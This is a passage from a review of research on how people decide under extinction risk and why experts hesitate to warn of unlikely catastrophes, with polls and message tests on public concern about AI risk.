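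The best strategy in the "keep" version is to play safe first and take risks later. A risky choice earns 4.25p more than a safe one on average (4.75p against 0.5p), but has a 5% chance of destroying all future earnings. It is therefore worth taking only once future earnings fall below 85p, which happens after 56 safe choices, because 5% of 85p is 4.25p.

Participants took more risks towards the end, but overall they were more cautious than the best strategy. 23% survived all 100 rounds, compared with the 10% who would have survived by playing perfectly. In the "lose" version, 57% survived, which was not significantly different from the ideal 67%. So ordinary people can respond sensibly to a risk of losing everything when they know the odds and face them repeatedly. *Decision making under extinction risk*, a later paper with three experiments, also found that people chose broadly fairly good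 strategies, but that scope insensitivity and neglect of what they could have earned later still affected their decisions.

People do worse when they must decide how much to spend on safety. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, players faced extinction risks of 2.5%, 5% or 10% in each round and could halve the risk with each £0.02 they invested. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones. Overspending on a 2.5% risk is compatible with the 30% threshold in Coleman's survey, because a 2.5% risk in each of 100 rounds would add up to a 92% chance of extinction, and players didn't have to fund hospitals or schools with the same money.

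In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025), Elga, Zhu and Griffiths studied how people divide a budget among several existential risks. Their 2,072 participants received a flat fee and split an imaginary $100 million between three independent threats, aiming to survive all of them. The overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each threat. If the chances of surviving two threats are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, which is better than the 3.2% from raising the 40% to 80%, even though the improvement looks smaller.

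Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats they were least likely to survive. Rewording the problem did not help, even when the researchers calculated for participants how many times greater the chance of survival would become. This resembles the result of Coleman's training experiment, but here the aim was fixed in advance, so different values cannot explain the errors. People's trouble with extinction may come partly from the reasoning itself. *Stage 1 Registered Report*, a plan for a study of individual and group decisions under extinction risk, proposes to test whether teaching people the best strategy or letting groups vote improves their choices.

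### Uses of the paper

The extinction paper has few documented uses so far. In the clearest, Maier and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint of it, then called *How important is the end of humanity?*, to support the idea that people are not sensitive enough to how much time extinction would take away. This goes somewhat beyond the paper's evidence, because Study 3 varied how many people would die, but none of the five studies varied how long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

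## Why people hesitate to warn, and attitudes to AI risk

Most people can't judge for themselves how dangerous a new virus or an advanced AI system is, so they rely on experts to warn them. But experts may have personal reasons to keep quiet. One possible reason is that someone who warns of an unlikely disaster knows they will probably look wrong. Coleman's other paper on catastrophe, the 2024 working paper *Crying wolf* by Caviola and colleagues, examines this reason in ten studies with 5,342 participants.

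### Why a good warning can look like a mistake

Suppose an expert correctly believes that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and persuades the government to pay for precautions. In 99 cases out of 100, the disaster wouldn't have happened even without the precautions, so the money looks wasted and the expert looks alarmist. The advice may still have been right, because a small chance of an enormous loss can justify the cost. But people tend to judge a decision by its outcome rather than by what the person knew when making it, which psychologists call outcome bias.

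*The social disincentives of warning about unlikely risks* (Caviola, 2024), a summary of the paper, illustrates this with a die. A player wins $10 on a four and otherwise pays $1. The average gain is 1/6 × $10 − 5/6 × $1, or about 83 cents, so the bet is good, but the player will lose five times out of six and may then regret it. An expert who warns society is betting other people's money and can foresee that they will be angry if the danger never arrives. Even judges and lawyers found a decision to warn less justifiable when the danger never arrived than when it did.

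Some loss of trust after a failed warning is reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the warner is sound, and the danger really has a 1% chance, or that the warner is a crank and the danger has no chance at all. If nothing happens, the listener's confidence in the warner should fall from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) = 49.7%

One quiet outcome should therefore hardly matter. After 100 such warnings and no disaster, confidence should be down to about 27%.

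### What people said they would do

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who believed that a new virus that would kill millions had a 5% chance of emerging within three years. They could urge society to spend $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Even if the virus killed only two million people, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives in expectation, at $100,000 each, so the warning was well worth giving. Half of the participants imagined warning under their own names, and half imagined warning anonymously. On average, the named group was less willing to warn than the anonymous group (4.56 versus 5.25 on a seven-point scale) and more concerned about blame (4.12 versus 2.90).

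Publicity seems to put people off, but the average participant still leaned towards a public warning, since 4.56 is above the midpoint of 4. All participants considered the same 5% risk, so this study cannot show that people fear blame more when a risk is unlikely.

Later studies compared unlikely risks with likely ones. In one, 539 Americans imagined that they were about to warn of a storm. For some of them, the storm would kill 100 million people but had only a 1% chance of happening. For the others, it would kill one million and was 99% likely. The expected deaths are almost equal:

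0.01 × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000

0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Participants then said how willing they would be to pay a quarter of their monthly income to give the warning anonymously. In another study, 498 elected local policymakers in the United States imagined writing a newspaper article about a 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. Finally, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences imagined warning of two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate.

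| Participants | Measure | Unlikely, severe risk | Likely, smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| US public | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| Local policymakers | Preference for signing the article (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

Higher numbers in the policymakers' results must mean a stronger preference for signing a warning, because policymakers favoured anonymity more for the unlikely risk, which has the lower figure. Both averages are well above the midpoint of 3, so policymakers leaned towards signing either warning. Neither they nor the participants in the storm study had the option of staying silent, so these two results show only how people would warn if they had to.

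The AI researchers reported a worry, but they may speak up despite it. Those who stay silent may do so because they don't believe in the danger. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that most AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat. Nearly a quarter of the responses in its survey mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI.

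A weakness of all three comparisons is that the unlikely risk was always the bigger one. Participants may have wanted anonymity because they would be announcing 100 million deaths, not because the announcement would probably turn out wrong. The researchers needed this pairing to keep expected harm equal, but a study with four storms, combining each probability with each death toll, could separate the two effects. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody lost income or faced an angry public, so the answers may overstate people's courage and how much they would pay for anonymity.

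In a repeat of the storm study, 381 Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity, whether or not the storm was likely. Caviola suggests that people in a more collectivist society may care more about what others think of them. Some participants may also have wanted anonymity because they feared punishment by the authorities.

### Going first

People were much more willing to warn of an unlikely risk if others had already done so. Caviola and colleagues attribute this to people sharing the blame and embarrassment if the group is wrong. Another possible reason is that someone who is the only one to see a danger has reason to think they are mistaken, and a second warning makes the danger more believable.

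The team also simulated how warnings spread. Experts who think a risk very likely, or who care little about their reputation, speak first and make it easier for the rest. Whether anyone warns can depend on one person. Suppose one of ten experts will warn alone, another only after one warning, a third only after two, and so on. All ten end up warning, but without the first, none do. Caviola thinks Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made it easier for others to warn about AI in this way. But a mistaken warning could spread just as easily, so a letter with many signatures may contain less independent evidence than it seems to.

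Famous experts may be unusually reluctant to be the first to warn. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) presents an economic model in which advisers grow more cautious as their reputation rises, when failure would reveal more about a highly regarded adviser's ability than success would. Otherwise, the pattern can reverse.

Objective evidence also made people more willing to warn. If anyone can see the asteroid, people have little reason to question the warner's judgment. Many warnings about AI rest instead on long arguments and expert estimates.

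### Anonymous warnings and false alarms

Caviola and colleagues suggest that institutions let experts warn anonymously. The public would see each expert's evidence, risk estimate and field of expertise, but not their name. Caviola also suggests that institutions regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, however speculative, so that experts who warn of a risk are only answering a question.

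The virus study cannot show that an anonymous system would work, because the researchers assured both groups that decision-makers would take their warnings seriously, which real decision-makers may not do. *How online misinformation works* (2025) explains that spreading false rumours can damage a person's reputation and sharing accurate information can improve it. Anonymity removes both incentives, so it protects careless or malicious warners as well as honest ones. An institution that knew the warners' names could check their credentials and past warnings, but only if experts trusted it to keep those names private.

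Anonymity also doesn't protect the people who have to act on a warning. An official who spends $10 billion on an anonymous tip would face the blame that the warner had escaped. The philosopher Huw Price described the problem for people in this position in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), which draws lessons from the dispute over cold fusion. Price uses the term "reputation trap" for cases where concern for reputation stops scientists from listening to mavericks whose views may matter when a lot is at stake.

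Routinely asking people to name risks would keep their names attached to their warnings, but it would also produce many more warnings, most of them about things that never happen. It is unclear how much harm this would do. In Carnation, Washington, a dam alarm has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. An experiment at the University of Washington, described by PreventionWeb, found that false alarms made people less likely to follow weather warnings. But *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, notes that researchers still disagree about whether this "cry wolf effect" exists.

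People may not think clearly about false alarms in advance, either. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, asked laboratory participants how much they would pay for warning signals of varying accuracy. When the danger was rare, participants did not lower their offers enough to account for the cost of false alarms. So people might pay for a warning system and then resent its frequent false alarms.

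Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks of AI, thinks society should accept many more false alarms. A warning is worth giving when the probability of the danger multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the harm of responding. If losing a flock is 100 times as bad as responding to an alarm, the shepherd should call whenever a wolf is more than 1% likely. Grace concludes in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that up to 99 false alarms are worthwhile to stop one attack. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, likewise argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

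One reader replied that false alarms also burden the neighbours who come running. For them, losing the flock might be only ten times as bad as answering an alarm, so they would accept just nine false alarms per wolf. They would stop coming long before the shepherd had reason to stop calling, and then nobody would answer when a real wolf came. This is a serious problem for Grace's argument, because experts who warn of a pandemic also ask others to make sacrifices. Another reader saw a valid reason to save one's credibility for when it is most needed, but agreed with Grace that people should stop overreacting to failed warnings.

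Grace proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them. Someone who gives each of 200 unrelated dangers a 1% chance should see about two of them happen, so people can use a long record to tell a careful warner from a crank. This works for storms but not for the end of the world, because "truly apocalyptic forecasts can only ever be observed in their failure," as David Rode of Carnegie Mellon University says in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Experts on extinction would have to earn credibility by predicting smaller events.

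The easiest remedy is for warners to state the probability. When a risk never materialised, participants in another of the ten studies thought the warner was more trustworthy and less to blame if the warner had said how likely it was. Research on weather warnings also suggests that people trust and follow warnings more when they include a probability (Insurance Journal, *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance*, 2015). A number may work better than a word, since Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) found a problem with negative terms such as "unlikely" in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*.

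### What the public thinks about AI risk

Recent polls suggest that many Americans now take the most extreme warnings about AI seriously. The pollsters do not draw on Coleman's or Caviola's findings, but they ask about some of the same beliefs. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. The figures are now 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put the share of all Americans with this fear at 63%, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Quinnipiac's respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about this threat.

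Wording probably explains part of the difference between polls. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the figure for concern about AI alone.

Few people treat the danger as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% expected extinction but didn't rank AI that high, only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Expecting extinction made almost no difference to voters' top priorities,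 which fits the weak link between perceived likelihood and priority in earlier surveys.

AI also rarely comes to mind when people think about extinction. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years. They compared the answers with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people chose up to three causes from a list.

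| Cause | In people's own words, 2024 | From a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Elsey and Moss suggest that people either do not think of AI until they see it on a list, or think of it but fear looking silly. The second explanation resembles the fear described in the warning paper, though Elsey and Moss do not draw on that paper. It is also less likely, because people have little reputation to protect in an anonymous online survey. Americans can give high odds when asked about AI directly. In an earlier survey that Elsey and Moss mention, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 15%, three times the median for extinction from any cause in Coleman's American surveys.

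### Which warnings move people

A public talk can raise people's estimates of AI risk, at least in the short term. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both surveys, out of about 180 present.

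The median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose between ranges such as 40–60% and the researchers used each range's midpoint. The mean rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The participants had chosen to attend, Soares was the speaker and co-wrote the study, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted. The study does not build on Coleman's or Caviola's work.

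In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about harms that people can picture in their own lives. They say that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They do not use the warning paper or Coleman's surveys to make this case.

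To test their advice, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which in each set was most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. This method ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked one might still persuade people. Each theme had only three messages, and participants were not asked to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a politician. The researchers also admit that they have no direct evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI. Their statement that concern about extinction was not clearly growing is out of date, given the rise among liberals. But Jain's poll supports their broader point that concern does not easily become a political priority.

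They hope that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* advises nearly the opposite, that people should say what they believe about AI openly and without embarrassment, because listeners notice shame and take the danger less seriously. If that is right, fear of blame could weaken even the warnings that experts do give. But the essay offers this as personal experience, and the message test did not vary how confident the speaker seemed.

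### Who has used the warning paper?

*Crying wolf* does not appear to have been published in a journal, and its documented uses are minor. In July 2024 a blog on ethics in psychology reprinted the abstract of Caviola and colleagues and applied it to therapists, who must sometimes alert clients to danger without seeming alarmist. The blog also credits the research with insights into how repeated false alarms reduce trust, but the paper is about why people hesitate to warn. Caviola's summary of the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and as a podcast for the same community.

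There is no documented case of a government, company or professional body setting up an anonymous warning system or routine risk requests because of the paper. Caviola suggests exploring and testing anonymous systems, but says they may not always be feasible.
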